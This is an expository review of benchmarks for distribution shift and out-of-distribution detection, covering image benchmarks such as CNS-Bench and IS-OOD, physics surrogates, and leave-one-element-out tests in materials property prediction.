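The scale s multiplies a set of weights and doesn't measure a physical quantity such as snow depth. When Dünkel and colleagues raised s by 0.5 and used CLIP to measure how strongly the picture showed the shift, the measurement rose in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of pictures at s = 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. The last step raised this percentage far less than the two before it, yet ConvNeXt-B lost the most accuracy at that step. Each class also has its own adapter, so s = 2 could mean heavier snow for a fox than for a school bus.

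The generator adds its own biases. If most snowy pictures in its training data show mountains, turning up the snow may also add mountains, and a classifier that fails could be reacting to either. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that failures can't always be attributed to the intended factor, and that a classifier may react to the difference between real and synthetic pictures. Even ImageNet-C doesn't isolate its factors perfectly, because its images are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a noisy picture is also slightly compressed.

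CNS-Bench addresses doubts about realism mainly by comparing its generated images with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs of ten kinds of object under shifts such as unusual weather. The paper trains a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs, then tests it on the real weather photographs and on generated images of the same kinds of object.

| Weather | Real photographs | Accuracy on real photographs |
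|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |

On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed at about 95% up to s = 1.5 and began to fall at 2, most of all for fog, but it remained higher than on the real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the difference to the real photographs, which also vary in quality and size and sometimes show only part of the object, as some of their examples clearly do. But we would also expect this result if the generated weather were too easy. Testing the same classifier on equally poor photographs taken in clear weather would help to separate the two explanations. Fog is the hardest weather in both sets, although 24 photographs are too few to support a firm conclusion about that.

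The evidence that the styles are realistic is stronger. After extra training on a mixture of generated pictures and ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R, the collection of artworks and cartoons, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by two points. The generated styles must therefore share something useful with real ones.

If Dünkel and colleagues' explanation for OOD-CV is right, it also shows a limitation of varying one factor at a time. Real snow often comes with poor light, a dirty lens and an animal half hidden behind a drift. Adapters can be combined, and they show pictures with both snow and a cartoon style, but all the benchmark's scores come from images in which only one factor was varied.

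### Robustness at one degree and at the next

The crossing curves in CNS-Bench are fairly close together. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, found much larger reversals with simpler pictures. They added random noise to MNIST's handwritten digits in ten equal steps, with a standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.8 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the lightest noise, using ERM and more than 20 methods for domain generalization. For each method, they took the three models that did best at the fourth step and tested them on slightly stronger noise.

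| Network and training method | Degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, SD | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

Accuracy at degree 4 is a poor guide to how fast it will fall as more noise is added. With ResNet-50, ERM and SD are practically tied at degree 4 and 22 points apart two steps later. With the small network, CAD is level with Mixup at degree 4 and more than 10 points behind it at degree 6. In the worst case, ResNet-50 with VREx lost half of its accuracy in a single step. Li, Hong and colleagues examined which parts of the digits two of the small networks relied on. The ERM model used small local details, which noise destroys, while the CAD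 model relied more on the digit's overall shape. Both cues work on clean digits, so a test on clean digits can't distinguish the models.

Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one either. Training on clean and very noisy digits did protect networks against all the lighter noise, but networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated ones than networks trained only on upright digits. Li, Hong and colleagues also made the small photographs in CIFAR10 darker and grainier. Training on moderately dark pictures improved performance at the milder degrees, while training on the darkest ones reduced it, even on the original photographs.

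Pretraining on web data did not remove the problem. On clean digits, a classifier built on CLIP's features matched a network trained from scratch, but in one comparison it fell more than 40 points behind at the lowest level of noise. Li, Hong and colleagues suspect that such noise is rare in CLIP's training data. *LAION-C* shows examples of noisy pictures in a similar web collection, but doesn't establish how common they are or whether training on noisy photographs helps with noisy digits.

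Li, Hong and colleagues use degrees only to order the test sets within one type of shift. Degree 4 of noise is not comparable to degree 4 of rotation, and the size of the step from 4 to 5 has no meaning of its own. The severity settings in ImageNet-C and CNS-Bench can be read the same way, except where a higher setting fails to produce a stronger shift.

### Checking the labels "easy", "medium" and "hard"

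*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent measurement alongside its severity labels. The benchmark tests neural surrogates, networks that predict the outcome of a physics simulation without running it. Its four tasks are rolling hot metal, forming sheet metal, designing electric motors and designing heatsinks. In each task, the simulations are split along the one input parameter that experts considered dominant, to create easy, medium and hard shifts.

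They point out that a difference in the input parameter can be a misleading guide to difficulty, so they also computed the proxy A-distance between the simulated outcomes on the two sides of each split. This measure is based on how well a classifier can tell two datasets apart. The table also includes the errors of one surrogate, Transolver, on the medium shift before any adaptation to the new data.

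| Task | Distance, easy | Distance, medium | Distance, hard | Error on familiar parameters | Error on new parameters, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 1.470 | 1.765 | 1.787 | 0.028 | 0.939 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.622 | 0.929 | 1.123 | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| Electric motor | 0.211 | 0.314 | 0.421 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| Heatsink | 0.765 | 1.767 | 1.995 | 0.225 | 0.560 |

Within each task, the distance rises from easy to hard, as it should. For hot rolling, Setinek and colleagues also show that another surrogate's error rises in the same order. But the labels are hardly comparable across tasks, since by this distance the easy shift in hot rolling is more than three times as large as the hard shift for electric motors.

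The distance predicts increases in error better than the labels do. The two tasks with large distances at the medium level have large increases in error, and the other two have almost none. But the distance can't replace a test of the surrogate itself. Hot rolling and heatsinks have nearly the same distance at the medium level, 1.765 and 1.767, yet Transolver's error grows more than thirtyfold in one and about two and a half times in the other. Calculating the distance also requires simulated outcomes for the new parameters, and engineers use surrogates to avoid running those simulations.

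## IS-OOD: grading each test image by its distance from the training data

ImageNet-C and CNS-Bench have severity levels because researchers altered or generated the images themselves. Most test images come with no record of how far they differ from the training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD), a benchmark that grades such images one by one. It tests methods for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flag individual inputs unlike the training data.

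### Scoring an OOD detector

An OOD detector flags an image when the image's score falls below a threshold. The simplest score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without picking a threshold. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn ID image gets a higher score than a randomly drawn OOD image. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

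Computing an AUROC requires labeling each test image as ID or OOD, and most benchmarks assign this label by class name. The ID images usually come from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. The OOD images come from classes with other names, often from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K.

### Class names at the margin

Long and colleagues show three ways this fails. A picture labelled "African bush elephant" counts as OOD because the ID class is called "African elephant". A picture labelled "food" counts as OOD even if the food is corn, which is an ID class. A picture labelled "athlete" counts as OOD even though the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, which is also an ID class.

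Popular OOD test sets often contain images that are really ID. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of 12 such sets. They found objects from ImageNet-1K classes in 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% from Species, but only 2.5% from a set of plants. Even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 70% on Places, because it could do no better than chance on the 59.5% of images that are really ID.

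Contamination also penalizes better classifiers. One supposedly OOD photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ID class. A strong classifier confidently recognized the oranges, which counted as a mistake. A weaker one guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for detecting an OOD image.

One remedy is to clean the data by hand. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image in their test set, NINCO (5,879 images in 64 classes), and left out any they were unsure about. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can distinguish from the ID classes. They excluded violas, for example, because a viola looks like a violin unless they are side by side. Long and colleagues object that this is laborious and depends on the judgment of whoever does the cleaning.

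### The heap of sand

Long and colleagues compare the problem of deciding which images are OOD to the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then removing grains one at a time will eventually leave a "heap" of one grain. Nobody can say which grain's removal makes it stop being a heap, and they argue that nobody can say how different an image must be from the training data to count as OOD. They propose measuring that difference instead of debating whether each image is OOD.

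The Viceroy butterfly is a borderline case. It has evolved to look almost exactly like the Monarch, an ID class, and all 525 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested labelled most Viceroys as Monarchs. Whether a Viceroy is OOD depends on how much the difference matters to the user, so Galil and colleagues count it as OOD by default but let users remove it. The athlete's T-shirt, however, is plainly a T-shirt, and the label omits it. In the survey by Bitterwolf and colleagues, at most 6.7% of the images in any test set were too unclear to judge as ID or OOD, so bad labels seem to be a much bigger problem than vagueness.

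### Splitting CLIP's features into two halves

Long and colleagues want to measure two shifts separately: semantic shift, a change in what the picture shows, and covariate shift, which here means a change in style, lighting or image quality. They take f, the list of CLIP features for an image or a text, multiply it by a matrix W and cut the result in two:

f_sem = first half of fW

f_cov = second half of fW

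W is trained to be orthogonal, so it only rotates or mirrors the feature space. The two halves together therefore keep all the information in f.

The training uses texts, because large image collections rarely record style, whereas it is easy to write the same style into many descriptions. Each step needs three texts, such as "a sketch of a fox", "a sketch of a bus" and "a blurry photo of a fox". The loss for the semantic half is

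L_sem = dist(fox sketch, fox photo) − dist(fox sketch, bus sketch) + α

where dist is the cosine distance between the semantic halves and α is a fixed margin. Minimizing this loss brings texts about the same object together and pushes texts about different objects apart. A second loss does the reverse for the covariate half, and a third keeps W orthogonal. Since CLIP places images near the texts that describe them, Long and colleagues then apply the same W to images.

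The semantic shift of a test image x is its distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image in the semantic half:

D_sem(x) = min over ID images x′ of dist(x_sem, x′_sem)

D_cov is defined the same way for the covariate half. In practice, IS-OOD uses the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise. It then divides each distance into eight levels, which sorts about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into an 8 × 8 grid.

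### Detectors across the grid

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors with the same ResNet-50 classifier. For each cell of the grid, they mixed its images with ImageNet-1K's test images and computed the AUROC. They summarize the results by "sensitivity", the slope of a line fitted to the AUROC across the eight levels. The table gives this slope for five detectors, in points per level. It is negative where the AUROC falls as the shift grows. Syn-IS is a second, synthetic test set.

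| Detector | Semantic, ImageNet-21K | Covariate, ImageNet-21K | Semantic, Syn-IS | Covariate, Syn-IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.59 | −1.95 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| KNN | 6.64 | −2.18 | 3.30 | 1.71 |
| MDS | 3.50 | −1.98 | 2.71 | 2.91 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | −0.56 | 2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.91 | −1.03 |

KNN and MDS measure how far an image is from the training data in the classifier's feature space. GradNorm uses the size of the classifier's gradients, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features before computing a score.

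On ImageNet-21K, most detectors gain nearly 40% in AUROC from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. AUROC barely changes for GradNorm and RankFeat, and Long and colleagues suggest that these two detectors may rely on low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture.

A detector with a steep slope isn't necessarily better overall. On the whole of ImageNet-21K, GradNorm has an AUROC of 70.1%, ahead of MSP at 68.0% and KNN at 65.4%. On images with larger semantic shifts, GradNorm comes last of the three at 73.0%, behind MSP at 79.5% and KNN at 78.7%. A single average would hide this change in ranking, which is a good argument for grading the images.

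KNN's first place for semantic sensitivity is somewhat suspect because KNN and the benchmark both measure distance to nearby training images, though in different feature spaces. On the images that Yang and colleagues cleaned by hand, KNN was the worst of nine detectors, with an average AUROC of 59.3%, compared with 79.8% for MSP.

### Extreme styles

ImageNet-21K contains few unusual styles, so Long and colleagues used an image generator to make Syn-IS. They combined ImageNet-21K's class names with 51 styles, such as watercolor, pixel art and papercut, and generated 5,000 pictures for each of the 64 cells.

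On ImageNet-21K, a larger covariate shift made OOD images slightly harder to detect for seven of the eight detectors. On Syn-IS, it made them easier to detect for five of the eight. Long and colleagues' explanation is that a mild change of style obscures the object, while detectors flag an extreme style, such as papercut, as OOD in itself. The increase in detectability is clearest for MDS, whose AUROC rises by 2.91 points with one level of covariate shift and by 2.71 with one level of semantic shift.

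GradNorm's insensitivity to semantic shift also disappears on Syn-IS, where its slope is steeper than MSP's. But its overall performance falls, which Long and colleagues attribute to the generated images: they tend to show a single object, while many ImageNet-21K photographs show several. GradNorm's flat slope on ImageNet-21K may therefore result as much from the photographs as from the detector.

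The IS-OOD paper concludes from ImageNet-21K that semantic shift influences detection most. Yang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a different network to measure each image's distance from ImageNet-1K, and compared photographs of new classes with artworks and cartoons of known ones. At equal distances, several modern detectors responded more strongly to the artworks. In a direct comparison, all nine detectors rated known classes in new styles as less familiar, on average, than new classes.

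The two results are compatible if ImageNet-21K's covariate levels cover only small changes in style. Its images are also spread unevenly over the grid. Of the 43,793 images at the highest covariate level, 88% are at the highest semantic level and none are at the lowest semantic level. Long and colleagues left out cells with too few images, so their average for extreme covariate shift comes mostly from images that are easy to detect because of their semantic shift. This probably makes covariate shift look less harmful than it is.

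IS-OOD also doesn't test whether a detector can accept a familiar object in a new style, because all its ID images come from ImageNet-1K. When Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) added such images in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, the AUROC of all nine CLIP-based detectors fell by roughly 4 to 7 points. On WILDS's satellite images, with 31 land uses treated as familiar and 31 as new, the best detector had an AUROC of only 56.4%.

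### Weaknesses of the ruler

IS-OOD measures distance using features from another model, CLIP. Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" and assume that its training covered everything in the benchmark. If they are right that some detectors use features CLIP can't extract, IS-OOD's grid doesn't measure shifts in those features. Li and colleagues, in their critique of OOD detection, found that the directions in a classifier's feature space that best reveal OOD data differ from one OOD dataset to the next. Choosing the best directions for one dataset made others harder to detect. They did not test CLIP's features, but any fixed measure of distance could have the same problem.

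Some evidence suggests that CLIP distances are at least consistent. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sorted whole datasets into near, mid and far by their CLIP distance from the training data. The order of the datasets was similar across three versions of CLIP, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 for distances between images. Distances between images and texts were unstable. This is a concern for Syn-IS because Long and colleagues graded its images by comparing the text prompts with ImageNet-1K images.

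The semantic and covariate halves don't separate cleanly either. Long and colleagues tested each half by using it to classify ImageNet-1K images. The semantic half was right 67.5% of the time, close to the 70.1% for CLIP's full features. If the separation were clean, the covariate half would do no better than chance, which is 0.1%. It was right 7.3% of the time, which they call extremely low. What counts as semantic is also a choice. IS-OOD treats "snow" and "beach" as semantic content because they are class names in ImageNet-21K, whereas CNS-Bench treats snow as a disturbance.

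Like other nearest-neighbour distances, this one doesn't account for density, so an unusual test image gets a low shift if ImageNet-1K contains just ten images like it. Some work on materials estimates density instead. Like the Wasserstein distance computed one feature at a time, this distance can also miss new combinations, such as a sketch of a fox when the training data contain only photographs of foxes and sketches of houses.

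Finally, researchers have to choose where each level begins and ends. Long and colleagues kept the intervals fairly even, but semantic and covariate levels have no common unit. If each covariate level were twice as wide, the covariate slopes would roughly double. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used a clustering method to set the number of groups, which was three for their main datasets but two for ImageNet.

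Galil and colleagues grade each new class by how confident the tested classifier is on images of that class, so they don't need an external measure. The drawback is that every classifier gets a different test. Long and colleagues also doubt that a classifier trained only on ID classes can judge the difficulty of new ones.

### Who sets the threshold

IS-OOD treats being OOD as a matter of degree, much as some philosophers answer the sorites paradox by letting "this is a heap" be true to a degree. Others hold that there is a sharp boundary that we can't discover. The graded approach works fairly well for research, since a curve over eight levels can be drawn without deciding where OOD begins. The evaluation still uses a yes-or-no label, though, because the AUROC counts every image in a cell as OOD, even at the lowest level.

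A detector in use has to accept an image or flag it, so someone still has to set a threshold on a graded scale. That person, rather than the people who name the classes, now draws the line, so the scale doesn't resolve the paradox. It is still an improvement, because the person setting the threshold can weigh the harm from missed warnings against the harm from false alarms, which class names can't reflect. An app that identifies mushrooms for foragers should flag anything slightly unfamiliar, while an app that sorts holiday photographs can accept much less familiar images.

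Another approach, failure detection, counts an image as OOD if the classifier gets it wrong. This separates ID from OOD sharply, but the same image can be ID for one classifier and OOD for another. Under this definition, Yang and colleagues found that none of the eight more complex detectors beat MSP.

### Telling kinds of shift apart

Two images can be equally far from the training data for different reasons and may need different responses, such as a cleaner lens for a blurred photograph or a new class for a new species. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that a single score can't always distinguish such cases. If many cat and dog pictures share a score of 0.7, one new distribution could have a larger share of cats at that score and another a larger share of dogs, while the distribution of scores stays the same. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that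 they are common. The same argument applies to any list of scores that different images can share, so using more scores helps but doesn't guarantee that the cases can be distinguished.

The paper's own method, DISC, uses a longer list of measurements. It adds noise to an image at several strengths, has a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) restore it, and compares the noisy and restored versions by pixels, structure, texture and other properties. With ImageNet as the training data, a small network used these measurements to identify which of five OOD datasets an image came from, with 62.0% accuracy. Using the combined scores of ten ordinary detectors instead gave 33.7%, and random guessing would give 20%. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, DISC was only slightly ahead, at 71.3% against 70.8%.

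The ImageNet test may be easier than it sounds, because two of the five datasets contain tiny images that could be recognized by their low resolution alone. The small network also needs labelled examples of each kind of shift, so it can't identify a kind that wasn't in its training data. DISC takes more computation than an ordinary detector, because the diffusion model has to process each image at many noise levels.

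For whole test sets, a simpler check can separate label shift from covariate shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) first tests whether a model's outputs differ between the old and new data. If they do, it estimates how common the disease is in the new data, adjusts for that, and tests again. The cause was label shift alone if the difference disappears, but the images have changed if it remains.

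## Materials prediction: leaving out one element or crystal type

Materials scientists usually define a shift by a chemical element or a type of crystal. For example, they remove every material that contains magnesium, train a model on the rest, and test it on the magnesium compounds. Models often pass this test easily, even though the training data contain nothing about how magnesium bonds with other atoms. This suggests that many of the test materials weren't far from the training data.

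The models in these tests usually predict formation energy, the energy a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its pure elements. Researchers use it to judge whether a new material is likely to be stable. Quantum-mechanical calculations of formation energy are slow, so researchers train models on databases of past calculations to estimate it quickly.

An early test in *ElemNet* (2018) withheld whole chemical systems from the training data, such as the compounds of titanium and oxygen. Titanium and oxygen could each still appear there in compounds with other elements, so leaving out an element altogether is a stricter test.

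### Over 700 tests

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests of this kind on three databases: the Materials Project (146,000 entries), JARVIS (76,000) and OQMD (about a million). They used six rules to choose the test materials. Three rules select materials that contain a given element, any element from a given row of the periodic table, or any element from a given column. The other three select materials by crystal symmetry, using the space group, point group or crystal system, in order from narrowest to broadest. They skipped any test set with fewer than 200 materials.

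The table shows their models, each with an in-distribution (ID) baseline from a random split of the Materials Project. Errors are in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

| Model | Input | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN, a graph neural network | Atoms, bonds and bond angles | 0.033 | 0.996 |
| GMP, a neural network | Electron density | 0.052 | 0.992 |
| LLM-Prop, a language model | Text description of the crystal | 0.063 | 0.981 |
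| XGBoost, boosted decision trees | 273 hand-designed features | 0.078 | 0.979 |
| Random forest, averaged decision trees | The same 273 features | 0.090 | 0.970 |

R² compares a model's squared errors with the spread of the true values:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true energy of a test material, ŷ is the predicted energy, and ȳ is the average true energy in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts ȳ scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

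When Li and colleagues left one element at a time out of the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and XGBoost in 68%. The clear failures were in the tests that left out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. Prediction was harder when a whole row of the periodic table was left out, but ALIGNN still had an R² between 0.95 and 0.97 for each of the fourth, fifth and sixth rows.

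Leaving out crystals with a particular symmetry made even less difference. ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 for every space group and above 0.98 for 88% of them. A slight stretch can turn a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so removing all the cubic crystals leaves very similar crystals in the training data. Li and colleagues therefore also grouped crystals by their resemblance to well-known structures, regardless of exact symmetry. The results were still good for every group they tried except crystals that resemble Heusler compounds, where ALIGNN's R² was 0.86.

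However, an R² of 0.95 is a lenient pass mark for ALIGNN. The share of variation it fails to explain can rise from 0.4% to 5%, more than twelvefold, and the test still counts as a success. R² also depends on how varied the test materials are. With a typical error of 0.2 eV per atom, R² is 0.96 if the true energies have a standard deviation of 1 eV per atom, and 0.84 if the standard deviation is 0.5. A low R² may therefore mean that an element's compounds have similar energies, rather than that the model predicts them especially badly.

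### Why most elements can be left out

A model can handle an element that is absent from its training data if the input describes the element by its properties. ALIGNN and the tree models represent each atom by attributes such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, so if magnesium is left out, its attributes still resemble those of other metals in the training data. One-hot encoding gives every element an arbitrary code, which doesn't show which elements are similar. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, found that replacing one-hot codes with physical properties significantly improved out-of-distribution performance, especially with small training sets.

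LLM-Prop, which treats an element's symbol as ordinary text, was the worst model in most of the leave-one-element-out tests, despite its respectable in-distribution score. In contrast, XGBoost needed very little data. Li and colleagues cut OQMD down to about 1,200 materials made only of the six metals from chromium to copper, and left out one metal at a time. XGBoost's R² ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.93 for a random split.

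The size of the training set had little to do with the failures on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Electronegativity didn't explain them either, because chlorine, bromine and sulfur also attract electrons strongly and caused no trouble. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the first model's errors and checked which features it relied on. For the three failures, chemical composition features mattered far more than crystal structure features. They concluded that these elements follow different chemical rules, which a model can't infer from the other elements.

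Bias explains part of these failures. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values. Such a bias can greatly reduce R². If every prediction were too high by one standard deviation of the true energies, the correlation would be 1 and R² would be 0. ALIGNN could be fairly useful for ranking oxygen compounds even though it fails almost completely when judged by R².

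The best model also depends on which element is missing. The random forest had the worst ID error of the five models but came first or second for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN was far ahead for easy elements such as iron and rubidium.

### Statistically and representationally out-of-distribution

These successes are hard to reconcile with an earlier result. *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* (2023) found that models trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project could do much worse on compounds added by 2021, even though the database had only grown and nobody had removed an element.

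To reconcile the two, Li and colleagues distinguish two meanings of OOD. A test set is statistically OOD if the distribution of at least one attribute differs from that of the training set. It is representationally OOD if its materials lie outside the region the training data occupy in representation space. All 700 tests are statistically OOD by design, but they may not be representationally OOD.

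They check this in three steps. First, they use UMAP to place the feature vectors of the training and test materials on a plane. UMAP finds each material's nearest neighbours in the full space and arranges the points so that neighbours stay close together. Second, they use kernel density estimation, as *OoD-Bench* does, to measure the density of training materials at each test material's position. Third, they count a test material as representationally ID if this density is above 0.001 and as OOD if it is below. Like the nearest-neighbour grading in IS-OOD, this gives every test example its own number, but it measures how many training examples are nearby instead of how close a few of them are.

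| Materials left out | Database | Features from | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | JARVIS | ALIGNN | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | JARVIS | ALIGNN | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | OQMD | ALIGNN | 13% |
| With five or more elements | Materials Project | ALIGNN | 92% |
| Containing any element of the fifth row | Materials Project | Hand-designed features | 93% |

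The method also shows differences within each test set. R² was much lower for the 24% of magnesium materials outside the training region than for the rest. For oxygen, R² was close to 0 outside the region and above 0.9 for the few materials inside it, even though they all share the label "contains oxygen".

The row for five or more elements bears on a well-known claim in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), which presented GNoME, a set of graph networks that found 2.2 million new stable crystals. The paper credited the networks with "emergent out-of-distribution capabilities at scale", and its examples included materials with more than four different elements. Li and colleagues object that 92% of such materials lie inside the training region even when the training data contain only simpler ones. This is physically plausible because a crystal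 of five elements consists largely of pairs and triples that also occur in simpler crystals. They also found that the error on these materials was lower than on ID test data, and that it fell steadily as the training set grew, without the sudden improvement that usually defines an emergent ability. Their objection concerns the evidence for generalization and doesn't cast doubt on the crystals that GNoME found.

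The journal version, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025), keeps these conclusions, including that most test data lie in well-covered regions. Its abstract is slightly more cautious than the 2024 one, reporting good performance in "many" tasks instead of "most".

### When more training data increase the error

Larger training sets usually reduce error on in-distribution data predictably, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. Li and colleagues found that this pattern also held for test sets inside the training region but not for those outside it.

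The most striking case is hydrogen, where ALIGNN was trained on OQMD materials without hydrogen and tested on materials with it. Increasing the training set from 10,000 examples to a million raised the error on hydrogen materials about fivefold, while the in-distribution error kept falling. The errors on hydrogen materials centred on zero with the small training set, but spread out and shifted upwards as it grew, so the model increasingly overestimated the energies. It apparently learned regularities from the extra examples that hold only in materials without hydrogen.

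Longer training had a similar effect. When fluorine was the missing element, XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose. Stopping at round 20 would have helped, but no one could have known this from ID data, because the ID error was still falling. Li and colleagues also tuned each model once on ID data and used the same settings in every test. Other settings might have kept the error lower, although someone working with a truly new element would have no data for choosing them.

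The hydrogen result shows a problem with measuring a shift by loss of performance. The missing element and the test materials stayed the same, but the shift became about five times as harmful because the training set included more materials of the kinds it already contained.

### Problems with the map

The division into inside and outside depends on a two-dimensional UMAP projection, which doesn't preserve density well. UMAP scales the distance between two materials by how far each is from its own nearest neighbours. Clusters with very different densities in the original space can therefore cover similar areas on the map, and a sparsely covered region may look well covered.

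The threshold of 0.001 has no meaning outside the map either. It is a density per unit of area, so doubling the map's width and height would divide every density by four and move some materials below the threshold without any change in the materials themselves. The 76% figure for magnesium is therefore less reliable than it looks, but the difference between 76% and 13% is probably too large to come from the map alone.

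A more basic difficulty is that ALIGNN's features come from the model under test. They may place an unusual material among familiar ones, as a classifier's features can in OOD detection. They also change with every training run, so the same magnesium compound can fall inside the region for one model and outside it for another. The fifth-row test doesn't depend on the model in this way, because its features were designed by hand before any training. In that test, 93% of the materials fell inside the region, so the main conclusion doesn't rest entirely on learned features. But people chose those hand-designed features because they bring out similarities between elements.

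Li and colleagues acknowledge that density predicts error only on average. In the fifth-row test, the average error fell as density rose, but some materials in dense regions still had large errors and some in sparse regions had small ones. The method is therefore more useful for explaining why a whole test set was easy than for judging whether the prediction for one compound is likely to be wrong.

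### Splits by local atomic structure

If leaving out an attribute usually gives an easy test, one remedy is to leave out a region of the representation space instead. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this, called SOAP-LOCO, in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*. SOAP describes each atom's surroundings numerically, and LOCO stands for "leave one cluster out". The method combines the descriptions of a material's atoms into one vector, clusters the materials by these vectors, and holds out each cluster in turn.

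The table compares SOAP-LOCO with an older version that forms clusters from features of the whole crystal. The errors are averages over 12 graph networks.

| Property | Older clusters: number | Error | SOAP-LOCO: number | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 50 | 0.544 | 40 | 0.300 |
| Shear modulus | 50 | 0.142 | 20 | 0.159 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 50 | 0.134 | 5 | 0.158 |
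| Band gap | 5 | 0.486 | 5 | 0.669 |
| Exfoliation energy | 50 | 46 | 40 | 65 |
| Superconducting temperature | 50 | 14.1 | 10 | 76.4 |

SOAP-LOCO gave the hardest test for every property except refractive index, and Tan and colleagues conclude that it creates exceptionally challenging distribution shifts. For most properties, though, the comparison favours SOAP-LOCO, because they chose its number of clusters to maximise the error, while the older method nearly always had 50. With five clusters, an average of 20% of the materials are left out of training, compared with 2% with 50 clusters, and a smaller training set can raise the error by itself. Band gap is the fairest comparison because both methods used five clusters, and SOAP-LOCO was clearly harder there.

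Like WILDS, SOAP-LOCO selects for large errors, so the size of the error isn't independent evidence that the clusters are far from the training data.

The name "local atomic structure" is slightly misleading, because SOAP-LOCO keeps a separate block of numbers for each element. Two crystals with the same arrangement of atoms but different elements therefore get quite different vectors. Leaving out one of its clusters may sometimes amount to leaving out a group of elements, which Li and colleagues had found harder than leaving out a type of structure.

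### "OOD" materials close to the training average

The *MOOD* benchmark (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026) gives more evidence that attribute labels can mislead. The researchers applied 15 rules, such as "contains oxygen" or "is cubic", to datasets for five properties. Each rule splits the materials into two groups, and the larger group becomes the ID data whether or not its materials satisfy the rule. The researchers trained four kinds of graph network on the ID group and compared the errors on the two groups.

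Only 153 of the 264 combinations of property, network and rule had a larger error on the OOD group. For refractive index, ALIGNN's error rose from 0.49 to 1.56 under the rule for halides (compounds of fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine) and fell from 0.50 to 0.16 under the rule for materials with a perovskite formula.

Yu and colleagues also measured how far apart the groups were in chemical composition, using averages and other statistics of their elements' properties. In several cases, the OOD group of highly symmetric crystals was closer to the ID average than a random sample of ID materials was. They attribute this to such crystals sitting near the centre of the training data, so that leaving them out removes a dense region rather than a remote one.

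This finding needs checking because two of the 15 rules appear identical. The benchmark defines both "cubic" and "high symmetry" as space group 195 or above. Yet for shear modulus, ALIGNN's error rises from 0.068 to 0.119 under the "cubic" rule and falls from 0.083 to 0.081 under the "high symmetry" rule. The same rule on the same data should give nearly the same result, so at least one of these splits probably doesn't follow its definition.

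The main purpose of *MOOD* is to test OOD detectors, and all 15 did little better than guessing. The best had an average AUROC of 53.1%. Kernel density estimation, which Li and colleagues applied to their maps, had 51.8% on the full feature vectors. We would expect roughly this if most of the groups lie inside the training region, because a detector can't separate materials that are mixed together.

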